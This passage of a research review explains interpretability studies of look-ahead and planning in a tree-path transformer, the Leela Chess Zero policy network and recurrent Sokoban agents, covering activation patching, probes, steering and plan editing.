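To test the climb, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of one layer's head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the matching height above the goal. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept close to 100% of its performance. On longer paths, the swap in the last two layers made the model give wrong answers with high confidence, so these heads must do something else there. They also replaced the activations at the register tokens with those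 from other trees. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, almost none on paths of five, and a large effect on longer paths, where the model has too few layers to complete the climb from the goal.

Only this kind of edit, of the three, acts on a plan. The last token holds a sequence of nodes that the model has yet to write, and the choice of the next node depends on it. The plan is short-lived, because the model has to repeat the climb for each node it writes. The model also shows no sign of search. The path in a tree is unique, and the network joins pieces because they overlap, without assigning values to rival routes. Brinkmann and colleagues measured how their changes affected the model's predictions, but they didn't redirect it by inserting a different route, as Bush and colleagues later did in Sokoban.

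### Other ways to find a path

Transformers also learn methods other than backward chaining for such problems, so the limit of one edge per layer isn't general. The models in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) had to name the next vertex on the way to a goal in graphs where a vertex can have several parents. They learned to store, for every vertex in parallel, the set of vertices reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets. If one layer has stored that vertex 3 is reachable from 1 and 5 from 3, the next can record that 5 is reachable from 1. The distance covered can therefore double with each layer, from one edge to two, four and eight, but training these models became harder as the graphs grew. In *Spectral Journey* (2025), a transformer that predicts shortest paths uses distances between learned representations instead of tracing the path layer by layer.

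A network can also avoid the limit by writing down its intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) mathematically analyses the tree task for a transformer that first writes the path from the goal up to the root and then reverses it. This spreads the backward climb over many tokens, which anyone can read in the text.

The merging of reachable sets also shows that look-ahead doesn't require a stored route. The model could choose correctly between two neighbouring vertices by checking which one's reachable set contains the goal. This uses information about a later state, but because the set has no order, the model could do it without representing the steps in between.

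## Look-ahead in a chess network (2024–2025)

Brinkmann and colleagues could explain their tree solver in detail partly because they had trained it themselves, on a task that one short procedure solves. Chess has no such procedure. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a strong network that was not built for research. They asked whether it looks ahead or relies entirely on heuristics, such as favouring a knight fork because of its shape on the board.

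### The engine without its search

In normal play, Leela combines its network with a Monte Carlo tree search, so the complete engine looks ahead by design, as MuZero does. Jenner and colleagues therefore switched off the search and studied only the policy network. This network assigns each legal move a probability in a single pass through its layers, without the extra rounds of internal computation that some later chess models use. It still plays well without search, and a bot running a slightly smaller Leela policy network this way reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

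The policy network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Leela has one position for each of the board's 64 squares, whereas a language model has one per token, and its attention heads can copy information between any two squares. At the end, the network scores each move using only the activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also represent future moves on the squares they involve.

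Leela's developers trained this version to reproduce the results of tree searches run by an earlier version. The network had to match in a single pass what a search had found by trying many continuations, which may have encouraged look-ahead.

### Which puzzles they kept

Many chess positions need no calculation, so Jenner and colleagues searched for positions where look-ahead was likely. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. They counted each side's turn as a separate move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second.

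They kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of the player's moves in the principal variation at least 50% probability and a tiny network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of them at most 10%. The tiny network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which kept the line close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the original set.

Because the puzzles were selected this way, the experiments can show that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions, but not how often it does so in an ordinary game. The filters also favour sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the opponent takes a piece the player has offered. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17% of selected puzzles. Leela also solves all these puzzles and the lines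 are nearly forced, so a probe for the third move is unusually likely to be right.

### One puzzle, square by square

In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White then moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate. Without the rook move, White would have lost a knight.

To patch activations, Jenner and colleagues needed a second board that was almost identical but on which the knight move no longer worked. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept changes that cut Leela's probability for the original move below 10% but barely affected the tiny network. A change that matters for an obvious reason would affect both. In this puzzle the change was on h6, on the file that a rook on h4 would control. They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced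 the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

| Square | Role in the puzzle | Where patching has the most effect |
|---|---|---|
| h6 | the boards differ here | early layers |
| h4 | the rook gives checkmate here on the third move | middle layers |
| g6 | the knight lands here on the first move, and the pawn takes it | late layers |

The effects on h6 and g6 are unsurprising, because the two input boards differ only on h6 and the network calculates the knight move's score partly from g6. But nothing in the network's design makes h4 important for a knight move to g6. The effect on h4 makes sense if the network stores information there about the coming rook move and uses it.

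The same pattern appeared across the whole set of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to about 37%.

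The opponent's reply had no comparable effect, even in puzzles where it lands on a square of its own. Jenner and colleagues don't know why. The reply may be too obvious to matter, or the network may rate the first move just as highly when the opponent's best reply is missing.

### Carrying information between moves

If the network uses information at h4 to choose a move to g6, some part of it must carry that information between the two squares. Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. An attention head has a weight for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares, which determines how much information it copies from one to the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight in L12H12 was for copying from the third move's target square to the first move's (h4 to g6 in the example).

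They then set this one weight, out of about 1.5 million attention weights, to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5. A drop of 1.5 would take a probability of 50% down to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights in L12H12 to zero together had much less effect. In most puzzles, removing the single weight had a smaller effect, so L12H12 is probably only one of several routes.

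The network would also have to work out what the third move achieves. Of its 360 heads, 78 have attention patterns that resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads that matched the piece making the third move from copying information out of that move's target square. If a rook moved from d4 to h4, for example, rook heads could not copy from h4 to any square except d4. They used puzzles that continue beyond the third move, so that there were later consequences to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

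Their last piece of evidence was a probe for the third move. It compares two squares at a time, in the same way that an attention head does:

score of square *y* = (*U* *h*ᵧ) · (*V* *h*₁) + *c*

Here *h*ᵧ denotes the activations at square *y*, and *h*₁ denotes those at the first move's target square. The researchers read that square from Leela's output. Training sets the matrices *U* and *V* and the offset *c*. The probe picks the square with the highest score as the third move's target, and a similar probe then finds the square that the piece comes from. Using activations from after layer 12, the probe picked the right target in 92% of puzzles held out of training, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela.

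*Evidence against learned search in a chess playing neural network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that these results demonstrate an algorithm or a form of reasoning. One alternative is that Leela has learned patterns that span several moves. It might recognise a knight sacrifice with a rook ready to swing across, much as a player recognises a familiar trick without calculating it. The square h4 would then matter because it belongs to the pattern. Recognising such a pattern would still count as look-ahead. It remains unclear how the network arrives at its information about later moves, and Jenner and colleagues say they can't describe the procedure precisely.

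### How far ahead, and in which positions

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles, including about 2,200 that were seven moves long. Since the two sides alternate, the seventh move is the player's fourth.

Patching the fifth move's target square affected the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect, and a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

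The results depended heavily on the type of position. Cruz codes each puzzle by numbering the target squares in order of first appearance. The knight sacrifice is coded 112 because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. The fifth move had a strong effect in puzzles coded 11223, where the opponent twice captures on the square the player has just moved to. The effect almost disappeared in 11233 puzzles, where the player's fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to.

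A similar ordering held for the third move and, less clearly, for the seventh. In some puzzles, L12H12 also copied information directly from the fifth move's target to the first move's target. So Leela may apply the same mechanism at different depths instead of separate rules for each. Some codes don't fit this account. In 12334, for instance, the head copied mostly from the third move, while Cruz expected it to copy from the fifth.

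L12H12 was most important in 112 puzzles, especially those that end in checkmate. Another head, L12H17, was more active in longer puzzles without checkmate. In three-move puzzles where all the target squares differ, no single head had a strong effect. Jenner and colleagues' most dramatic result, about a single attention weight, therefore applies mainly to one family of positions.

Cruz also found that probes could identify the opponent's moves with high accuracy, although patching the squares of those moves had no strong direct effect. The network may use this information indirectly, or it may not use it much.

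### Two lines at once

Jenner and colleagues had looked at only one line per puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether Leela compares several. Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and assigned a high probability to one continuation of each. The two lines also had to use different squares for the player's moves, and the best line couldn't end in checkmate. Only 609 puzzles qualified.

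Patching the target square of the third move in either line often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other line. L12H12 copied information within each line, with little sign of copying between them. This is good evidence that the network can hold information about later moves in two lines during the same pass.

The result is weaker evidence that the network compares the two lines. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of B's first move raises the probability of A's. The result would look the same if the network scored each first move separately, using what it had stored about that line, and the lines affected each other only when the scores were converted to probabilities. One could call that a simple form of evaluation, since each line's future affects its score. But Cruz didn't identify a value for each line that the network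 uses to choose between them, and cautions that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz also built some positions by hand in which two different first moves led to checkmate. In one, Leela chose neither move, although L12H12's attention, while weak, still went mainly to the squares of the two mating lines.

### Finding the win and not playing it

Such failures are common. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network, although they put its size at about 95 million parameters. To see which move it would choose if it stopped early, they set the contributions of all layers after a chosen point to zero and passed the result to the normal output stage. This technique, the logit lens, gives a full set of move probabilities for every layer.

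In many puzzles, the correct move was the network's top choice at some middle layer but not at the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. One is a checkmate in two that starts with the queen capturing on f1. The network has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. The last column gives this estimate after each move.

| Move | Layer 0 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final layer | Estimated chance of winning afterwards |
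|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (correct) | 45.7% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.02% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% | 0.3% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.2% |

The network's final choice is a quiet queen move, even though it evaluates the resulting position as an almost certain loss. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen move.

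But a correct favourite in a middle layer doesn't prove that look-ahead found it. The capture on f1 already leads at layer 0, and early layers tend to favour captures of any kind. The middle layers might be right by luck, without look-ahead ever finding the mate, or look-ahead might work as usual and the last layers override its result.

To decide between these explanations, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles, filtered much as Jenner and colleagues had filtered theirs. Patching showed the same progression, with the third move's target important in the middle layers and the first move's target important later. Removing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In the queen example, it cut the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Probes found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten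 puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones.

Look-ahead therefore hadn't generally failed, though the signs of it were somewhat weaker than in solved puzzles. Removing the single weight also affected which move led before the override. Among forgotten puzzles where patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still led one layer before the end, that move lost its lead in 29.9% of cases when the weight was removed. This is the best evidence that look-ahead helped produce the middle-layer solutions in at least some puzzles.

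### What overrides the solution

In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions.

They measured this with the hand-written evaluation terms of an older version of Stockfish, another chess engine, which score such things as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much a term would change on average if Leela chose moves with that layer's probabilities:

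average change = Σ π(*m*) × Δ*c*(*m*)

Here π(*m*) is the probability of move *m*, and Δ*c*(*m*) is how much the move changes the term. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent. Later layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats.

A steering vector that made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles when added one layer before the end. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a far larger gain than random vectors produced. The network solved 519 additional puzzles and lost 129 that it had solved before.

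These results support the idea that a preference for safety overrides answers the network has already found, but they don't isolate that effect. The edit was large, about half the typical length of the activations at that layer. With it, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit did more than restore discarded answers. A network that gives less weight to threats will play more sacrifices, and in these puzzles a sacrifice is often correct whether or not look-ahead has found the continuation. Sandmann and colleagues say they don't know how the network implements the preference.

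They ruled out the explanation that training had taught Leela to avoid these moves. They ran the tree search that produces its training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. If such positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the winning move. Whatever its effect on sacrifices, the last layer makes Leela much stronger overall. In a tournament between versions of the network cut off at different layers, the full network was rated 2268 and the version without the last layer 1670.

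This seriously complicates predicting a network's behaviour from its activations. A researcher who decoded the third move and found the attention head that uses it would have good reason to expect Leela to play the line, but in thousands of these puzzles it plays something else.

### Disrupting a line and installing one

Jenner and colleagues removed Leela's information about a future move, or replaced it with information from a board where the move no longer worked, and the correct first move became less likely. This doesn't establish that putting other information in the same place would lead the network to a different, specific line, and none of these studies made Leela follow a line the researchers had chosen.

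Cruz's test with two lines comes closer to editing a plan, because disrupting one line often shifts Leela towards the other. But the network had already found both lines by itself. Sandmann and colleagues changed Leela's moves by altering a general preference that applies to every position, rather than by specifying where the rook should go on the third move.

For the puzzle with the knight sacrifice, a researcher would have to write a different third move into the activations and check whether Leela then chose the first move that prepares for it. Even if this worked, the edit would last only one turn, because the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied receives only the current board and would have to find the line again after the opponent's reply. The recurrent Sokoban agents, by contrast, keep their state between moves, and researchers have replaced one of their planned routes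 with another.

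## Reading and editing the plans of a Sokoban agent (2024–2025)

Two groups looked for stored routes in Sokoban agents at about the same time. Both used DRC(3,3), the version with three layers and three ticks per move. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million steps, and it then solved 97.3% of new unfiltered levels. Taufeeque and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, trained theirs for two billion steps. Both groups read routes with linear probes and changed their agents' behaviour by editing the routes.

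### Two facts about each square

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stores its plan in the most obvious way, as a list of moves in order, such as left, left again, then up. They used linear probes on a whole layer of the hidden state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. Each probe had 10,240 weights but did only slightly better than a probe on the raw board. If the agent kept such a list, it wasn't in a form that a linear probe could read.

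Predictions about places worked much better. For each square, Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each label is either a direction or "never", meaning not again in that episode. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so they can be assigned only after the episode ends. They also change during play. Once the agent has entered a square, the entry label for that square describes the next visit, or becomes "never" if there isn't one.

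The box directions were easier to read than the agent's own. On the second layer, the agent-direction probes had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.83, about 0.1 below the box probes. The baseline on the raw board scored only 0.23 for "right" and zero for the other three directions. Letting the probes see patches of up to seven by seven squares raised their scores only slightly, so the network seems to store what it predicts about a square at the matching position in its hidden state.

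Taufeeque and colleagues gave their probes the activations of all three layers at once, 192 numbers per square. They tested the probes on hard levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. Their agent probe predicts the direction in which the agent will leave a square, not the direction from which it will enter. Their box-direction probe correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, the median solution of an easy training level is 30 steps long.

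### From squares to a route

Suppose the box probe gives these answers for part of a made-up board:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | never | never | never | never (target) |
| Row 2 | never | never | never | up |
| Row 3 | never | right (box) | right | up |
| Row 4 | never | never | never | never |

Following the answers from the box gives right, right, up, up, which takes the box to the target. The agent's route is longer. If it starts in column 1 of row 3, it pushes the box right twice, walks down and then right to get below the box, and pushes it up twice. The agent-direction probe would show the two extra moves as entries into the third and fourth squares of row 4.

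Bush and colleagues drew the real probes' predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows tended to form connected paths from particular boxes to particular targets, and early in an episode they often made up a complete solution. These connections are informative because each probe reads one square at a time, without access to its predictions for neighbouring squares. If the predictions were based only on local clues, each arrow could still be plausible, but there would be no reason for the arrows to join up across the board.

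The routes also contained mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a path. Most were in the agent's own walking route, especially where it wasn't pushing a box, and the agent nearly always corrected them in later steps. Bush and colleagues think the agent mainly plans routes for the boxes and fills in its own movements where it needs them.

Bush and colleagues also tried boards without a player, which the agent had never seen in training and could not affect. The probes still showed routes from boxes to targets. On some of these boards the plan later vanished, and the researchers don't know why.

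### More ticks, better plans

To watch a plan develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra ticks (three per step). They applied the probes after each tick and compared their predictions with what the agent eventually did. The average F1 rose over the 15 ticks in every layer, for both boxes and the agent. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the planned box routes grew longer as well as more accurate.

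F1 measures agreement with the agent's later behaviour, so the rise alone shows only that the plan settles. The evidence that plans also improve comes from the levels the agent solves. Taufeeque and colleagues compared runs with and without six thinking steps. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, its usual mistake without it was to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Levels that needed more thinking also tended to have longer optimal solutions. More time didn't always help. The agent solved one level with up to 16 thinking steps but failed it with 32 or more.

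The best-known figure for this gain is a 4.7% rise in success rate, but the papers disagree about how many thinking steps produce it. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute it to six steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to showing the network the first board ten times. Both papers credit Guez and colleagues, who made their agents wait for up to ten steps and reported a gain of about 5% on medium levels. The ten repeats fit that design better, but Taufeeque and colleagues used six steps in their tests, so the 4.7% could be their own measurement. The safest reading is a gain of roughly 5% from six to ten extra steps.

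Bush and colleagues built a set of levels to find out what the agent does with the time. Each has a corridor with a target in its only entrance and a box right next to that target. Another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward, but it shuts the agent out of the corridor and loses the level. The agent has to push the near box out of the way instead. The longer the corridor, the more thinking steps the agent needed before it could solve at least half of the levels:

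| Corridor length | Thinking steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

This pattern alone also fits the rules-of-thumb account of DRC agents, in which extra ticks only give information time to spread across the board. But the probes showed that a planned path was spreading. In the examples with the longest corridor, the agent at first planned to push the near box onto the near target. During the thinking steps, its planned path grew backwards from the far end of the corridor, and when the path reached the entrance, the first push changed.

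The plans also responded to changes in the board. In five hand-built examples, Bush and colleagues added a wall across the planned route after the agent's first step. Over the next few steps, another route replaced the blocked one in the plan decoded by the probe. When they instead removed a wall to open a shortcut, the plan switched to the shortcut in three of five examples. They suggest it kept to the longer route in the other two perhaps because the network treats some routes as finished. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the results show that such revisions happen but not how often.

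A network can form a readable plan even if it has no memory between moves. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe on a ResNet, which has no such memory, and the probe predicted box directions on medium levels with an F1 of 84.5. The ResNet computes its plan from scratch at each move, so the plan improves through the early layers but not over successive moves. Bush and colleagues also found readable plans in a ResNet, and could redirect the network by editing those plans.

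### When the plans appear in training

If these plans are why thinking steps help the agent, the plans and the benefit should appear at about the same time in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent after every million training steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes for each copy because the correct labels depend on the agent's behavior, which changes during training. They also counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels each copy solved with five thinking steps than without them.

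The probes' accuracy and the benefit of extra thinking time rose together, mostly early in training. Copies whose plans were hard to read gained little from extra time, and the gain became reliable only once the probes could read the plans fairly well. The copies whose plans became more accurate during the thinking steps also solved more levels afterwards.

However, many abilities improve in the first 50 million steps, so any two of them will be correlated. If the gain from thinking had appeared before the plans, that would have been evidence that the plans don't cause it. But the correlation can't show that they do, so the researchers had to change the plans to test this.

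### Sending the agent the long way round

Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent can walk either route to the area with the boxes and targets. In the other, it can push one box along either route to a target. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. The edit had to make it solve the level by the long route.

They did this by adding the probes' weight vectors to the hidden state. At every step, they added the vector for "never" on every square of the short route. On the long route, they added the vector for the correct direction only on the first square, and stopped once the agent had entered that square or pushed the box off it. They tested each layer separately with five sets of probe vectors and five sets of random vectors of similar size.

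| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 200 levels of each type were eight rotated and reflected versions of each of 25 designs, so the test is less varied than one with 200 separate designs. Results also varied widely between sets of random vectors. For the agent's route in layer 3, their success rates averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so some sets must have worked often and others hardly at all. Perhaps any large disturbance on the short route can stop the agent from taking it. Even so, the probe vectors did much better than the random ones in layer 3 for both kinds of route.

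The box probes were most accurate on layer 2, but edits to the box's route worked best on layer 3, so the layer where a plan is easiest to read is not necessarily the best one to edit.

In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the probes decoded the long route from the hidden state a few steps after the edit. This route included squares that nobody had marked, so the network had filled in the rest itself. However, the "never" vectors might work like an imaginary wall, in which case the edit would change the agent's map and leave it to find a new route, as the maze edits did. Leaving these vectors out reduced the edits' success much more for the agent's route than for the box's. The agent's route therefore seems to depend heavily on which squares it avoids, while a single arrow does more to redirect a box.

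Another test avoids this problem because it marks no square as "never". Bush and colleagues made another 200 levels with a blockable corridor that the agent could not solve without thinking steps. In some runs they added a vector at the corridor's entrance representing the agent stepping in, which is the part of the plan that normally takes extra time to form. In others they added a vector representing the near box being pushed out of the way. With these edits, and still without thinking steps, the agent solved levels it had always failed. An edit that only disrupted the agent's usual behaviour would be unlikely to make it play better.

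The edit marking the agent's step into the corridor was highly successful in layer 2, but the edit marking the box's new direction did no better there than random vectors. In layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the agent edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects, in or just after layer 2, that entering the corridor conflicts with blocking it, and then updates the box's route in layer 3.

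### A more precise edit

Taufeeque and colleagues' edit adds just enough of the probe's vector to raise the wanted logit to the target α. In the made-up square with activations (2, −1, 0.5), the probe's output is "up". The vector for "left" is (0.5, −1, 0), its squared length is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the logit for "left" is 2. To change the output to "left" with α = 6, the edit has to raise that logit by 4, so it adds 4 / 1.25 = 3.2 times the vector. If the logit were already above 6, the edit would change nothing.

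The table compares this with adding the vector once and with the full edit for probes with several answers, which also sets the other logits to zero.

| Edit | Activations | Up | Left | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, −1, 0.5) | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Add the "left" vector once | (2.5, −2, 0.5) | 3.5 | 3.25 | −3.5 |
| Raise left to 6 | (3.6, −4.2, 0.5) | 4.6 | 6 | −6.8 |
| Raise left to 6 and set the others to 0 | (−4, −8, 2) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

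The last edit gives the clearest answer but moves the activations furthest. With only three numbers, there is just one way to satisfy all three conditions. The real probes read 192 numbers per square and choose among five answers, which leaves far more room to find a small change. Taufeeque and colleagues tried several values of α and report the best, which were 30 for box directions and 10 for agent directions.

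They ran the edits at moments from ordinary play on hard levels. If the agent is about to push a box up, for example, the edit could send it left, right or down instead. The average measure counts each attempt separately. The best-case measure counts the moment as a success if at least one of the three directions works without an obvious deadlock, such as a box stuck against a wall.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked on average | Best case |
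|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best-case measure because the agent seemed to follow an edit only when the push didn't lead to a deadlock. If so, the average measure would be too harsh, since avoiding deadlocks is sensible. But the jump from 49.3% to 82.5% isn't itself evidence that deadlocks explain the failures, because the best-case measure allows three tries. If each try independently had a 49.3% chance of working, at least one would work in 1 − 0.507³, or about 87%, of cases. For agent direction, the same calculation gives about 20%, close to the measured 20.7%.

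The differences between the rows matter more than the choice of measure. A probe can predict which box the agent will move next slightly better than it can predict the agent's direction, but editing either prediction seldom changes the next action. Only editing the box directions has a strong effect. However, the test may underrate the agent directions. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) explain that the network uses its plan for the agent's movements only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and their test included moments when it was.

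### Why the success rates can't be compared

Bush and colleagues' 98.8% success rate can't be compared directly with the 7.1% that Taufeeque and colleagues report for agent direction. Bush and colleagues counted a success when the agent solved a whole level by the longer route, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues counted a single action in the chosen direction. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show that one group had a better method or an agent that was easier to steer.

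The agents also had very different alternatives. Bush and colleagues' levels always contained another route that worked, so an agent that followed the edit could still finish. On a hard level, most alternatives to the planned push may achieve nothing or make the level unsolvable, and an agent with any safeguard against bad pushes will resist them. Bush and colleagues also edited many squares at once instead of one, and repeated the edit throughout the episode. The agent probes differ too, since one predicts how the agent enters a square and the other how it leaves.

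Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their test, with 24,000 attempts on difficult levels, is more rigorous than Bush and colleagues' test on 200 handcrafted levels, and that difficult levels require their more precise edit. Their test is more informative about ordinary play, but Bush and colleagues' test is better evidence that the edited information works as a plan, because the agent carries out a whole sequence of moves that fits the edit.

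### What happens when the editing stops

Taufeeque and colleagues found that when they stopped pushing the agent towards a poor plan, in most cases it formed a better one and followed that. If the edit had simply replaced the old route, the agent should have kept following the edited one.

In one nearly empty level, the researchers used the box-direction probe to lead the agent along a roundabout route for four steps. The agent followed each edit, but switched to a simpler path on the fifth step, when they stopped editing. In a level with two equally good routes, however, an edit on the first step alone was enough to keep the agent on whichever route they chose. Without an edit, it took three steps to the right, came back and went left.

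An inserted plan can therefore last if it is as good as the alternative, but the network tends to correct a worse one. Taufeeque and colleagues think this may be partly because their single-square edits left the old plan in place on the other squares. Bush and colleagues kept adding the "never" vectors for the whole episode, so their results don't show whether this explanation is right. Either way, the network keeps recomputing its plan from the board, so controlling the route at one moment doesn't give lasting control over the agent.

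### Pacing

The agent sometimes walks in a small loop before it touches a box. This changes nothing on the board, and every step carries a penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and found 13,702 such loops on the medium validation levels, most of which began within the first five steps. They propose that the agent has learned to pace because the network keeps computing while it walks, and a better plan gains more reward than the extra steps lose. In their version of the game, six wasted steps incur 0.6 in penalties and delay the later rewards, whereas a careless push can lose the reward of 10 for finishing the level.

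They first compared plans inside and outside the loops at matching points in the episode. On hard levels, the box-direction F1 was 51.1 at the start of a loop and 68.1 at comparable moments without one. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 elsewhere. So the agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces. Part of this faster improvement could be because a poor plan has more room to improve.

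Replacing the loops gave stronger evidence. When the agent was given six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. Taufeeque and colleagues also stopped the agent just before a loop and made it stand still for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path for at least 30 steps as it would have after the loop. This makes sense if the loops mattered because they gave the agent time.

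Finally, they trained new agents that could wait instead of moving, for a smaller penalty. These agents waited more often when the penalty for waiting was lower, but the combined number of steps they spent waiting and looping stayed roughly constant. The share of medium levels they solved fell from about 70% to 60%.

These experiments show what pacing does for the agent and why training would reward it, but not that the network keeps track of when the agent is pacing. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop had an F1 of only 31.0, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. Taufeeque and colleagues describe most loops as deliberate, but the agent may just have learned to make harmless moves while no push looks good enough.

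### Larger levels

The agent trained only on ten-by-ten boards. Its convolutional recurrent layers can process boards of other sizes, but its output head cannot, because it flattens the grid. To test whether planning would carry over to larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues kept the recurrent layers unchanged and replaced the head.

On the last tick, a probe can read information about the agent's next action from the third layer at every square. The researchers built a replacement for the original head that combines these readings across the board to choose an action, and fitted it on 3,000 ordinary levels to copy the original. This crude replacement chose the same action as the original head 77.9% of the time on medium validation levels. They then tested it on a public collection of levels, without further training the recurrent layers.

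| Size of level | Solved |
|---|---|
| No larger than ten by ten | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| Larger in one dimension | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Larger in both dimensions | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of those in training, and one of them needed 128 thinking steps. A network that had memorised routes for ten-by-ten boards could not have solved these levels. Its low score on small levels suggests that size was only part of the difficulty. The collection includes puzzles that the researchers found hard, and the new head often chose a different action from the old one.

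To separate size from difficulty, Taufeeque and colleagues drew long but simple levels in which the agent pushes boxes through a zigzag of lanes. The agent solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares. On levels of 16 by 16 and larger, it got boxes through some of the lanes but never found the full route to the targets, however many thinking steps they gave it.

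## How the Sokoban network builds its plan (2025)

Probes could read the Sokoban agent's route, but they couldn't show how the network worked it out, or why it failed on simple levels of 16 by 16 squares. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered the DRC(3,3) network that FAR.AI had already probed and edited. Their paper, *Interpreting learned search*, is an earlier version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They based much of their explanation on the network's weights, which are the same for every level, so the explanation should also apply to levels on which nobody has recorded activations.

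### Path channels

Each of the 96 channels in the network's hidden state is a grid of numbers laid out like the board. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected them all by hand and sorted them into groups.

| Group | What the channels mark | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | squares from which the agent will move in one particular direction | 10 |
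| Combined path | planned moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | the agent's next move | 8 |
| Entity | targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | unclear | 21 |

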